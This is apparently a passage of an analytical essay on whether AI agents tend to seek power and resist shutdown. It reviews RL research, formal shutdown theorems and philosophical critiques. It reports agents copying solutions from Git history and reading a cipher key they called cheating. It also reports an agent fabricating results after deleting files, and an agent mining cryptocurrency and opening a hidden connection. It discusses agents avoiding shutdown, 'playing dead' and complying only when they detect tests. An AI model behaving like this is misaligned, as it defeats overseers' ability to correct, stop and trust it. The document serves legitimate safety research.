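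Mathematical reasoning seems to work somewhat like this. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model, which has had only pretraining, with a copy trained by reinforcement learning. Training raised accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model start with "Alright" was enough to recover 35%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart.

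A model that reasons before it acts can also construct a plan within a single episode. Suppose an agent has a two-hour task and reads that an administrator will switch it off in an hour. It could work out that delaying the shutdown would let it finish, even if no training episode had involved an administrator. Training would only need to have reinforced a general habit of finding and removing obstacles. The sampling calculation is therefore a poor guide to what such a model can do, although it still describes which complete plans reward has directly reinforced.

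### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model should solve more problems when each model gets one attempt, but the base model should catch up when each gets many attempts.

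Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern across several model families in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), and the base models generally ended up ahead. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest questions it had solved on another benchmark, they found valid reasoning for 24. Similarly, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 problems on which a model's single most likely answer was correct only after training, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

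Agents that use tools might be different, because they can combine actions in ways that repeated guessing can't replace. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the base model had missed, and missed one that the base model had solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence is weak. On mathematics problems, which the training hadn't covered, the trained model gained three and lost three, so differences of this size can arise by chance.

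A controlled experiment helps explain the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained very small models on artificial problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved success only in the first few attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, also increased the share of harder problems they could solve within 128 attempts. In another experiment, the models learned to solve problems set in a new context if 1% of the pretraining data consisted of very simple problems in that context, but not if 0.1% or less did.

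Combining skills is less predictable. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could already solve the separate parts of a problem chain, but reinforcement learning taught it to solve chains of three to five problems only if earlier training had included chains of two. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found more transfer in a number game, where trained models solved larger problems and used combinations of steps they hadn't practised. Problems that need a very different strategy are the hardest. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on these stayed near zero in most settings, and Sun and colleagues' models were also weak on them.

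So reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model can already do occasionally, but it sometimes extends the model's abilities. Sun and colleagues' puzzles show that it can extend them further with the right intermediate rewards. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion weights, so training larger models for longer may add more. But amplification alone could be enough for power-seeking, since a pretrained model may already produce the relevant plans occasionally. To do the sampling calculation, we need to know how often it does so in realistic training environments, and we can't infer that from success rates on mathematics and puzzles.

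### Exploits found during training

Agents do find strategies that their developers didn't intend. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), coding agents that were supposed to fix a program found the official solution in the project's Git history (its record of past changes) or downloaded it from the internet. The developers then blocked access to both. These exploits were easy for training to reinforce because they take only a few commands, which a pretrained model already knows, and bring reward in the same episode.

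An agent can also use an exploit that gets it no points. *Tmax* (2026) reports two clear cases, both of which scored zero, from tests of a 9-billion-parameter agent after reinforcement learning. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program. It called this cheating in its reasoning but submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files and made up the results.

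The case closest to power-seeking comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent called ROME. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers traced it to episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

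Mining took computing power away from training and didn't help with the tasks, so task reward is unlikely to have reinforced it directly. It may have come from pretraining, or from a broader tendency to try whatever the tools allowed. The developers call these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but they don't identify a further goal that the money or the connection served. We also can't tell whether reinforcement learning made these behaviours more common without knowing how often they occurred before it.

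### Which strategies training can reinforce directly

Training can directly reinforce a power-seeking strategy if the model tries it, doing so raises reward before the episode ends, and this happens often enough to stand out from the noise. Many small strategies meet these conditions. An agent might give itself extra permissions to get past an error, take more than its share of computing power to finish on time, or disable a timer that would stop its work. Resisting shutdown also meets them if training includes shutdowns that the agent can prevent and that would reduce its reward.

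Training mostly can't discover larger strategies directly. An agent that copied itself to an outside server, saved resources for future tasks or behaved well for months to win people's trust would usually see no benefit before the episode ended. An agent in a sandbox can't take control of important institutions at all. A trained model could do these things only by generalising from something else, such as a habit of acquiring access that carried over to a setting where the access lasted, or by constructing the plan itself to pursue a goal it had learned in training.

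The same limits apply to training a model not to seek power. If the model never attempts a takeover in training, developers can't penalise one, and a takeover plan it knows from pretraining may survive unless other safety training happens to affect it. Changing the reward function can shift a model between strategies that it samples and that earn reward within an episode. Whether the model would carry out a plan lasting months depends much more on what it learned to pursue during those short episodes and how that generalises to new situations.

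## The extension to learned goals: training-compatible reward functions

Retargetability concerns what happens across many training runs with different parameters. Developers usually have one trained network and want to know what it will do in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar approach this by counting only the goals that fit the network's behaviour in training. They assume that the network learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used.

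### Goals that fit the training data

The model divides the states of an MDP into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A reward function is training-compatible if, in every visited state, the action the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward under that function. The training-compatible goal set contains all such reward functions.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" both fit everything the agents did on these levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.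 This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It may have done so more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

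The compatible set in CoinRun contains far more than these two goals. It also includes a reward function that rewards coins in familiar levels and lava in unfamiliar ones. The definition places no limit on the rewards of states the agent never visited, and the theorem depends on this.

### Swapping the shutdown reward

The agent now enters a new state, where one action always leads to a terminal shutdown state and the others keep the agent running. The agent visited none of these states in training. Krakovna and Kramar count the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas the 2021 paper counts it at every step after the agent shuts down.

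A recurrent state is one that the agent can keep returning to. Let V be the expected number of visits to such a state when the agent heads for it and keeps coming back, with each visit discounted by γ for every step of delay after the first. If the agent arrives after k steps and then stays, V = γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). The proof requires V to be greater than 1. Any positive γ is enough for a state one step away, but γ must be above 0.5 for a state two steps away and above about 0.82 for a state ten steps away.

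Let T be the reward of the shutdown state and S the reward of a recurrent state with V > 1. Leaving ties aside, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that shutting down is best under some compatible goal. Then T > V × S, because the agent could have gone to the recurrent state instead. Since V > 1 and S isn't negative, T > S.
2. Swap T and S. Neither state appeared in training, so the new reward function still fits the training behaviour and belongs to the compatible set.
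3. Shutting down is now worth S, and the recurrent state is worth V × T. Since V × T > T > S, the agent keeps running.

If there are n recurrent states with V > 1, each goal that favours shutdown gives n different goals that favour continuing, one for each place where the large reward T can go. We can undo each swap, because T is the largest reward among the states involved and we can tell from its position which swap took place. No two swaps therefore produce the same goal. By Theorem 3.6, the retargetability result, goals that favour continuing outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to one, so their share is at least n/(n + 1).

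With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals in each orbit favour continuing, excluding goals that favour neither choice. How many states count depends on the agent's patience, measured by γ. Suppose three of the nine are one step away, three are two steps away and three are ten steps away. At γ = 0.9, all nine count. At γ = 0.7, the furthest three don't, and the guarantee drops to 6/7, or about 86%.

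The actual share can be much higher, because shutdown gives its reward only once, while staying on gives rewards repeatedly. Suppose all nine states are one step away, γ is 0.9, and every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Staying in the best of the nine is worth ten times that state's reward, so shutdown is optimal only if its own reward is more than ten times as large as that state's. The chance of that is one in ten billion. If shutdown gave its reward at every step, the chance that it would be optimal would be one in ten.

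Counting the shutdown reward at every step can also break the proof. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 per step, a room two steps away is worth 0.95 per step, and γ is 0.9. Shutting down earns 10 and going to the room earns 8.55. After swapping the two rewards, shutting down earns 9.5 and going to the room earns 9, so the agent still shuts down. Whether to count the shutdown reward once or at every step depends on what the agent values. An agent that cares what happens in the world after it is off could value shutdown at every later step, and counting the reward once excludes such agents.

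### The six assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- The goal is a random draw from the compatible set, with every member equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

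Negative rewards can reverse the result. If shutdown gives a reward of −1 once and a room gives −2 at every step, the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutdown gives −2 once and the room gives −1 at every step, which at γ = 0.9 adds up to about −10, so the agent still shuts down.

The last assumption lets the proof swap rewards in the new situation without changing the training behaviour. If the agent could return to its training states, their rewards would also affect its choice, and swapping them could change how it behaved in training. CoinRun meets this assumption because an agent in a level with a misplaced coin can't get back to a training level. But a deployed system that avoids shutdown would often go straight back to familiar work, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

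The proof also seems to need a condition that isn't on the list. Suppose the agent could have reached the new state during training by taking an action it never took. Moving a large reward to a recurrent state beyond the new state might make that action the best one, and the swapped reward function would then no longer fit the training behaviour. CoinRun avoids this problem too, because no action in a training level leads to a test level.

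The first assumption is doubtful even for small networks. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, no single goal of the kind the theorem assumes describes both the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to those values. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor carried on through it all 114 times it got there.

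*The Veto Variable* points out that the result still relies on an idealisation, which is now training-compatibility instead of optimality. The agent no longer has to be optimal for its training reward, but it still has to act optimally for some reward function, and we have to know how likely each function is.

### Thorstad's albino snake

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) mainly argues against the equal-probability assumption. Suppose you find someone's pet albino snake unattended. You have never been in this situation, but you would presumably walk away rather than steal it. Adding bad options, such as killing the snake or using it to scare children, hardly changes this, as in his example of the old lady. An agent that fits the assumption walks away with probability at most one half, and each added bad option lowers that probability. The agent may have learned not to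 steal goats and garden snakes, but that learning doesn't affect what it does with an albino snake.

Thorstad argues that leading AI systems don't work like this, because they learn to represent features such as snakes and theft and apply what they learn about a feature to new cases. A system that has received shutdown requests before may therefore recognise an unfamiliar one and comply, especially if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could make systems safer, but the theorem doesn't establish either point.

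He also notes that "equally likely" needs a definition when there are infinitely many reward functions. One could cap the rewards and round them so that only finitely many functions remain, but Krakovna and Kramar don't choose a method.

### Which swaps survive when states share features

The objection can be made precise if permutations act on feature weights, as they did for the items in Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose a delivery robot's goal gives weight p to delivering a parcel and weight c to complying with an instruction to stop. In training, the robot delivered parcels when it could have stood idle, so p ≥ 0. When someone told it to stop before it had delivered a parcel, it stopped, so c ≥ p. The compatible set contains every pair (p, c) with c ≥ p ≥ 0.

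The robot is now in an unfamiliar building, and someone tells it to shut down. It can comply, or it can carry on and deliver a parcel in any of nine rooms. To leave repeated rewards aside, let each outcome pay once. Shutting down is worth c and each room is worth p, so shutting down is at least as good as carrying on under every compatible goal. Unless c and p are equal, the swaps now lead out of the compatible set:

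- **Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one room.** That room would be worth c and the other eight p. But all nine rooms have the same features, so no pair of weights can give them different rewards.
- **Swapping the two weights.** This gives a possible goal, but a robot with that goal would have ignored the instruction in training.

The building may also have features that never came up in training. Suppose shutdown has a new feature worth v₀, such as being off permanently rather than pausing, and room i has one worth vᵢ. Training does not constrain these weights, so every rearrangement of them stays in the compatible set. But the robot has a learned margin in favour of complying, m = c − p. If shutdown was best before the swap, exchanging v₀ and vᵢ makes room i better than shutdown only if v₀ − vᵢ is greater than m.

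If the ten new weights are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability m + (1 − m¹⁰)/10:

| Learned margin m | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 97% |
| 1 | 100% |

The top row matches the theorem's figure for n = 9. It describes a robot whose learned preferences don't favour either choice, so only the unfamiliar features matter. Thorstad's snake belongs near the bottom of the table, because most people's aversion to stealing far outweighs anything new about an albino snake.

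The robot's training behaviour shows only that m isn't negative. More demanding training could show a higher minimum for m. If the robot stopped even when this meant leaving five parcels undelivered, then c ≥ 5p, and the margin is worth at least four parcels. Whether that is enough depends on how much the new features matter to the robot, which nobody can infer from its behaviour in training.

### When the learned feature is the wrong one

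CoinRun shows how learning by features can go wrong. The agents learned to prefer moving to the right instead of reaching the coin, and they kept that preference after training.

The same can happen to the delivery robot. Suppose that in training, every instruction to stop came from one control panel. The robot might have learned to give weight to instructions (c₁), to messages from that panel (c₂), or to both. Its behaviour in training requires only that c₁ + c₂ ≥ p. In the new building, someone gives the instruction aloud, so only c₁ counts. With c₁ = 3, c₂ = 0 and p = 1, the robot shuts down. If we swap the values of c₁ and c₂, the goal still fits the training behaviour, but the robot doesn't shut down.

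This counters any claim that learned features guarantee good behaviour in new situations. But it doesn't restore the theorem's result about a majority of goals, because this swap pairs each goal with only one other, however many rooms there are. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know which of the two features training tends to select.

Experiments suggest that training often favours some compatible goals over others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In the CoinRun and maze experiments, the mistakes were also consistent across repeated training runs. If each run had drawn a goal at random from the compatible set, the agents should have gone to many different places in the new levels. CoinRun is therefore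 evidence both that networks can learn unintended goals and that training does not weight all compatible goals equally.

Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn an unintended goal when it is simpler than the intended one or the agent can achieve it more often. In another of their games, only opening chests earned reward, and each chest needed a key. They trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. An agent can thus learn to pursue more of a resource than is useful for the task, for reasons unrelated to counting goals.

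In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad replies that such mistakes become rarer and less varied as systems train on a wider range of situations. Many of the known examples involve very simple systems, and none comes close to the kind of error that would disempower humanity. He adds that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, though a model that can explain this may still make the mistake when carrying out a task itself.

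The evidence on wider training mostly supports him. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. However, in a maze where agents were rewarded for reaching cheese near the top right corner, they kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

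In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that rare exceptions may not be enough to stop training from producing a policy that always pursues the unintended goal. As with rare shutdown attempts, a policy that gets only the exceptions wrong can still come close to the best possible average reward, so training that stops just short of the optimum could produce such a policy. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is.

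Their remedy is to keep training on the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. If training gets within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case shortfall, the policy is within ε of optimal on any mix of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods based on this idea misgeneralised less than standard training but still misgeneralised in some cases. The guarantee also requires that developers can create the situations that separate the two goals and score them correctly. To apply this to shutdown, they would need realistic training versions of the requests that matter most.

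### Small changes to a safe environment

Krakovna and Kramar's new state has no connection to training, but many differences between testing and real use are small. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that accepts shutdown will keep doing so after a small change.

They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which compares states by their rewards and by what can happen next. The distance between state s in one environment and state s′ in another is

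d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [c_R × |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + c_T × W(s, s′, a)]

where c_R and c_T are positive weights that add up to 1. W is the average distance between the possible next states, after pairing them up as closely as their probabilities allow. Since W depends on further distances of the same kind, the measure takes the whole future into account. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to its closest counterpart in the other.

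By this measure, splitting a robot's Off state into "off at the desk" and "off in the cupboard" changes nothing if both have the same reward, because the distance between the two copies is zero. Such splits could, however, overturn the majorities in the orbit counts.

Their first theorem concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose that every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within N steps on average, wherever it starts. In any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal then shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, as long as no other state closely resembles shutdown.

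Gunter and colleagues prove that the theorem fails without the last condition, using an agent that "plays dead". Suppose an update replaces a robot's Off state with a sleep mode, in which the robot can try to wake up at each step with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both states give a reward of 0, and c_T = γ = 0.9, then the distance between the two states is less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the robot never shuts down permanently, and if it keeps trying to wake up, it succeeds after 1,000 steps on average.

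Their second theorem applies to a fixed policy, such as a trained language model's, and doesn't need a reward function. It limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the environment changes. With one shutdown state and small enough changes, the fall per unit of change is less than

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

where λ is a number below 1 that gets closer to 1 the longer the system tends to run before shutting down. At λ = 0.9 the limit is 110, so a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability by up to 11 percentage points. At λ = 0.99 it is 10,100, and the same change could lower the probability by any amount. The size of a change also grows with the number of states and with how sharply the policy responds to its input, so even a slight rewording could count as large for a language model.

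Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to be useful. Their definition of safety is also narrow. An agent that resists shutdown for a while and then gives in still counts as safe, and adding a small random chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment pass the first test. The first theorem requires the agent to be nearly optimal for the known reward function, so it doesn't protect against goal misgeneralisation.

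The second theorem may also become less useful as models improve. It compares situations by the distance between the model's internal representations of them. A more capable model is better at distinguishing a test from real use, so its representations of the two will be further apart, which weakens the guarantee. Developers can at least measure directly whether that distance is growing.

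## What the theorems predict once an agent's goals are partly known

Someone forecasting what a particular AI system will do usually knows something about its training, its behaviour in tests and the options it will have once deployed. The theorems leave most of this out. A result about the majority of possible goals can at best provide a starting probability, which the forecaster should then adjust using the other evidence.

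### Updating a default

Suppose 90% of an agent's possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, and we start by treating all the goals as equally likely. The odds of avoidance are then 9 to 1. Suppose also that the evidence from the agent's training and behaviour is 50 times as likely under goals that favour accepting shutdown as under goals that favour avoiding it. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 9 to 50, so the probability of avoidance falls to 9/59, or about 15%.

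Evidence can also raise the risk. If the evidence is 50 times as likely under goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown as under goals that don't, the odds of avoidance become 450 to 1, a probability of 99.8%.

Passing many shutdown tests is much weaker evidence about an agent's goals if the results are not independent. Suppose agents whose goals favour accepting shutdown comply in every test, while agents whose goals favour avoiding it comply two thirds of the time. Each pass is then 1.5 times as likely from the first kind of agent as from the second, and if the tests are independent, ten passes are about 58 times as likely. But suppose instead that two thirds of the second kind recognise tests and comply in all of them, while the rest never comply. Ten passes are then no stronger evidence than one, and the probability that the agent's goals favour avoiding shutdown falls only from 90%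 to 86%.

If every goal in Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible set is equally likely, good behaviour in training can't lower the probability that the agent will resist an unfamiliar shutdown request. Good behaviour can lower that probability only if the agent's goals in training are connected to its goals in the new situation, for example by shared features.

In an online exchange, one participant pointed out that a result about an ensemble of agents is weaker than a proof that an individual agent will probably seek power. Elstner agreed about Turner's work but thought Krakovna's extension applied more directly to individual agents. That extension still needs a probability for each goal the agent might still have.

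### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

Tarsney makes the starting probabilities explicit and drops the assumption that an agent adds up discounted rewards. His agent moves through a finite decision tree. It chooses the branch at some points, the branch is random at others, and every path ends in one of at least three final outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives a lottery, which is a probability for each final outcome. The agent has a utility for each outcome and picks a plan with the highest expected utility.

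To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random under three conditions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is.
- Every region of possible assignments has some chance of coming up.
- The chance that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

An instrumental goal is then a ranking of the positions an agent could move to. It is weakly convergent if, in any choice between two ranked positions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

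Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, and compares ranges in four ways:

| Position A gives more power than position B if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | Absolute |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A's lotteries extend beyond a relabelled copy of B's in every direction | Strict |

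The first comparison gives some support to the idea that most agents would try to survive. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so only one lottery is open to it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers everything that destruction does and usually more. The second comparison applies to all-purpose resources such as money or computing power, if they really help with any goal. An agent will then give up at least a little, or take at least a small risk, to get them.

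Real choices rarely fit the first two comparisons exactly, because most actions rule something out. The third comparison shows why extra options needn't make a position more attractive. In Tarsney's example, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets the agent choose between the same lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped and a second lottery that favours outcome 2 even more. An agent goes down if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and up if it prefers outcome 1. The second lottery never changes which way it goes, so each direction is equally likely.

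### When power doesn't rank the options

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions can be convergent, even weakly, under these assumptions. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With ten possible outcomes, it works like this:

- **Eliminate.** The agent rules out one outcome, and the other nine each have a probability of 1/9.
- **Boost.** The agent raises one outcome's probability to 3/12, and the other nine each have a probability of 1/12.

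An agent that is easy to please might give nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the tenth a utility of 0. It prefers to eliminate the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 from boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please might give only one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It prefers to boost that outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 3/12, compared with 1/9 from eliminating one of the others. To predict which kind of influence a random agent will choose, we need to know which kind of agent is more common, and Tarsney's three conditions are consistent with either being more common.

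Prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, no option is better than absolute power, and almost absolute power is nearly as attractive.

For example, suppose an agent faces three equally likely outcomes. It can instead try to gain absolute power. If it succeeds, it gets its favourite outcome, and if it fails, it gets its least favourite. When the three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the share of agents that try is:

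| Chance of success | Agents that try |
|---|---|
| 30% | None |
| 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | All |

The middle rows depend on how we draw the utilities, but the first and last don't. Above a two-thirds chance of success, every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will try, so learning more about its utilities wouldn't change the forecast, though learning more about its situation might. For example, an agent that already had a 95% chance of its favourite outcome and a 5% chance of its least favourite would try only if its chance of success were above 95%.

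Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will have less predictive value if there are many future agents and none can hope for anything close to absolute power. His notion of power also doesn't imply conflict. If friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

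### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also grants that an agent's desires are random, but finds less support for the usual list of convergent goals. He assigns each possible course of the world a random number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The numbers are independent of one another, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average.

The main difference from Tarsney's argument about survival is that Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choice. Being destroyed and surviving but doing nothing are therefore different worlds, even if everything else is the same, and the agent may prefer either one. So an agent that survives can no longer bring about every world that its destruction would.

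Gallow proves that, in a single decision of this kind, a random agent is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. The best act has to be preferred to every alternative, so no act can have more than a 50% chance of being the best. Each of n acts also has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, or 25% when there are three acts.

Within these limits, the agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance. To prove this, Gallow assumes that the desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread for every world. If an act leads to different worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the spread of its expected utility is proportional to

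√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for one with two equally likely results and 0.5 for one with four. When an act could lead to many worlds, good and bad results tend to average out, so the act is less likely to be either the best or the worst option. The agent chooses these three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, the same figures as in Gallow's illustration.

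The effects can be much larger when choices come in sequence. In one of his examples, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and the value of each resulting world comes from the same distribution, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being the best. The agent therefore has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day, even though it is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes.

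The agent also leans towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. There are three possible worlds, and keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two of them. If the three worlds' values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

### Why Gallow doesn't predict a takeover

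Gallow doesn't think these tendencies support the claim that a superintelligent AI would probably disempower or eliminate people. Attacking people might leave more to chance, because their response would be hard to predict. A future without people might offer the agent fewer choices, since other agents tend to force it to make decisions. People could threaten an agent's present desires, but they could also help satisfy them.

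An agent can also prefer further choices without preferring survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. With up to ten rounds there are 11 plans, and ten of them begin with Russian roulette. An agent equally likely to pick any plan would usually take the risk.

He adds that one act can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

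This last point is weaker for sequences of choices. In the comments on an online draft of the paper, a reader argued that most agents with random desires would gain technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow replied that more plans may follow a step that gains power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader answered that nearly all the best plans can begin by improving technology even if, for any two complete plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. The reader also proposed a case without either effect, in which everything is predictable and technology makes each later action more powerful without adding to the number of actions.

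Whether technology helps in such a case depends on how the agent's desires are related. Suppose an agent has ten steps to change a number that starts at 0, and each step can move it by up to 1. The agent can instead spend the first step on technology that lets each of the other nine steps move the number by up to 10. If the agent wants the number to end at a particular value, and that value is equally likely to be anywhere from −90 to 90, the agent needs the technology for 89% of the possible values.

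But if the agent gives an independent random value to every complete sequence of actions, and equally many sequences follow each first step, then technology is no more likely than any other first step to begin the best sequence. Other commenters on the draft objected to this independence assumption, because worlds that share features should have related values. The objection is right if the aim is to model useful AI systems, since someone who wants a clean kitchen usually doesn't have an unrelated opinion about every order in which a robot could wash the plates. With more realistic desires, general-purpose technology could be more attractive than Gallow's results suggest, and concern for people could also carry over from one situation to another.

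### What a default is worth

Turner and colleagues suggested treating the orbit majorities as a default until we have information about an agent's goals. The work of Tarsney and Gallow makes this harder, because the default depends on the decision and on how we sample the goals, and some pairs of options have no default.

The description of the options matters too. The robot with ten end states from earlier had three different defaults, depending on how the modeller described them. Here is what evidence with a strength of 50 does to each:

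| Description of the end states | Default chance of avoiding shutdown | Evidence favours accepting | Evidence favours avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ways to be on, one way to be off | 90% | 15% | 99.8% |
| On or off | 50% | 2% | 98% |
| Nine ways to be on, 90 ways to be off | 9% | 0.2% | 83% |

The direction of evidence this strong matters more than the default, but the default still matters if we need to be very confident. To bring the probability of avoidance below 1%, we would need evidence with a strength above 891 if the default is 90%, but only above 99 if it is 50%.

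Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is a good argument for investigating an agent before deploying it, but it doesn't establish what we should believe afterward. Tarsney also leaves open whether real AI agents will have anything close to random goals.

Thorstad uses Gallow's results to argue that if we assume little about the designers, we should expect only a few modest tendencies, such as preserving options. In his later paper, he argues that a stronger forecast needs assumptions about the system's architecture, capacity to learn and training. This seems right. We already know a good deal about how objectives come from designed rewards and human data, so a forecast that assumes little should have little weight unless what we know has almost no bearing on shutdown.

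### The facts that matter most

Carlsmith lists conditions an agent must meet before it would rationally seek power against its developers' wishes. It must act on plans, follow them through and consider plans that involve gaining power. It must also care about results far enough ahead to use the power it gains. If an agent has ten minutes to finish a coding task and cares about nothing afterwards, extra computing power may arrive too late to help. An agent helping a company grow over five years has much more time to use it.

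Even then, seeking power has to be better than the alternatives. Carlsmith compares the choice to that of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. It depends on how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught and how happy she is in her job. We can put these into a simple formula, in which the agent seeks power if

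p × A − (1 − p) × F − I > N

Here p is the chance of success, A is the value of the power gained, F is the cost of failure, I is the agent's objection to what it would have to do, and N is the value of its best alternative. Suppose A and F are 100, I is 10 and N is 20. The table shows whether the agent seeks power if we change one fact at a time:

| Change | 50% chance of success | 90% chance | Certain success |
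|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | Yes |
| The benefits come too late to matter to it (A = 0) | No | No | No |
| It objects strongly to what it would have to do (I = 90) | No | No | No |
| It has a much better alternative (N = 80) | No | No | Yes |
| It fears failure much more (F = 800) | No | No | Yes |

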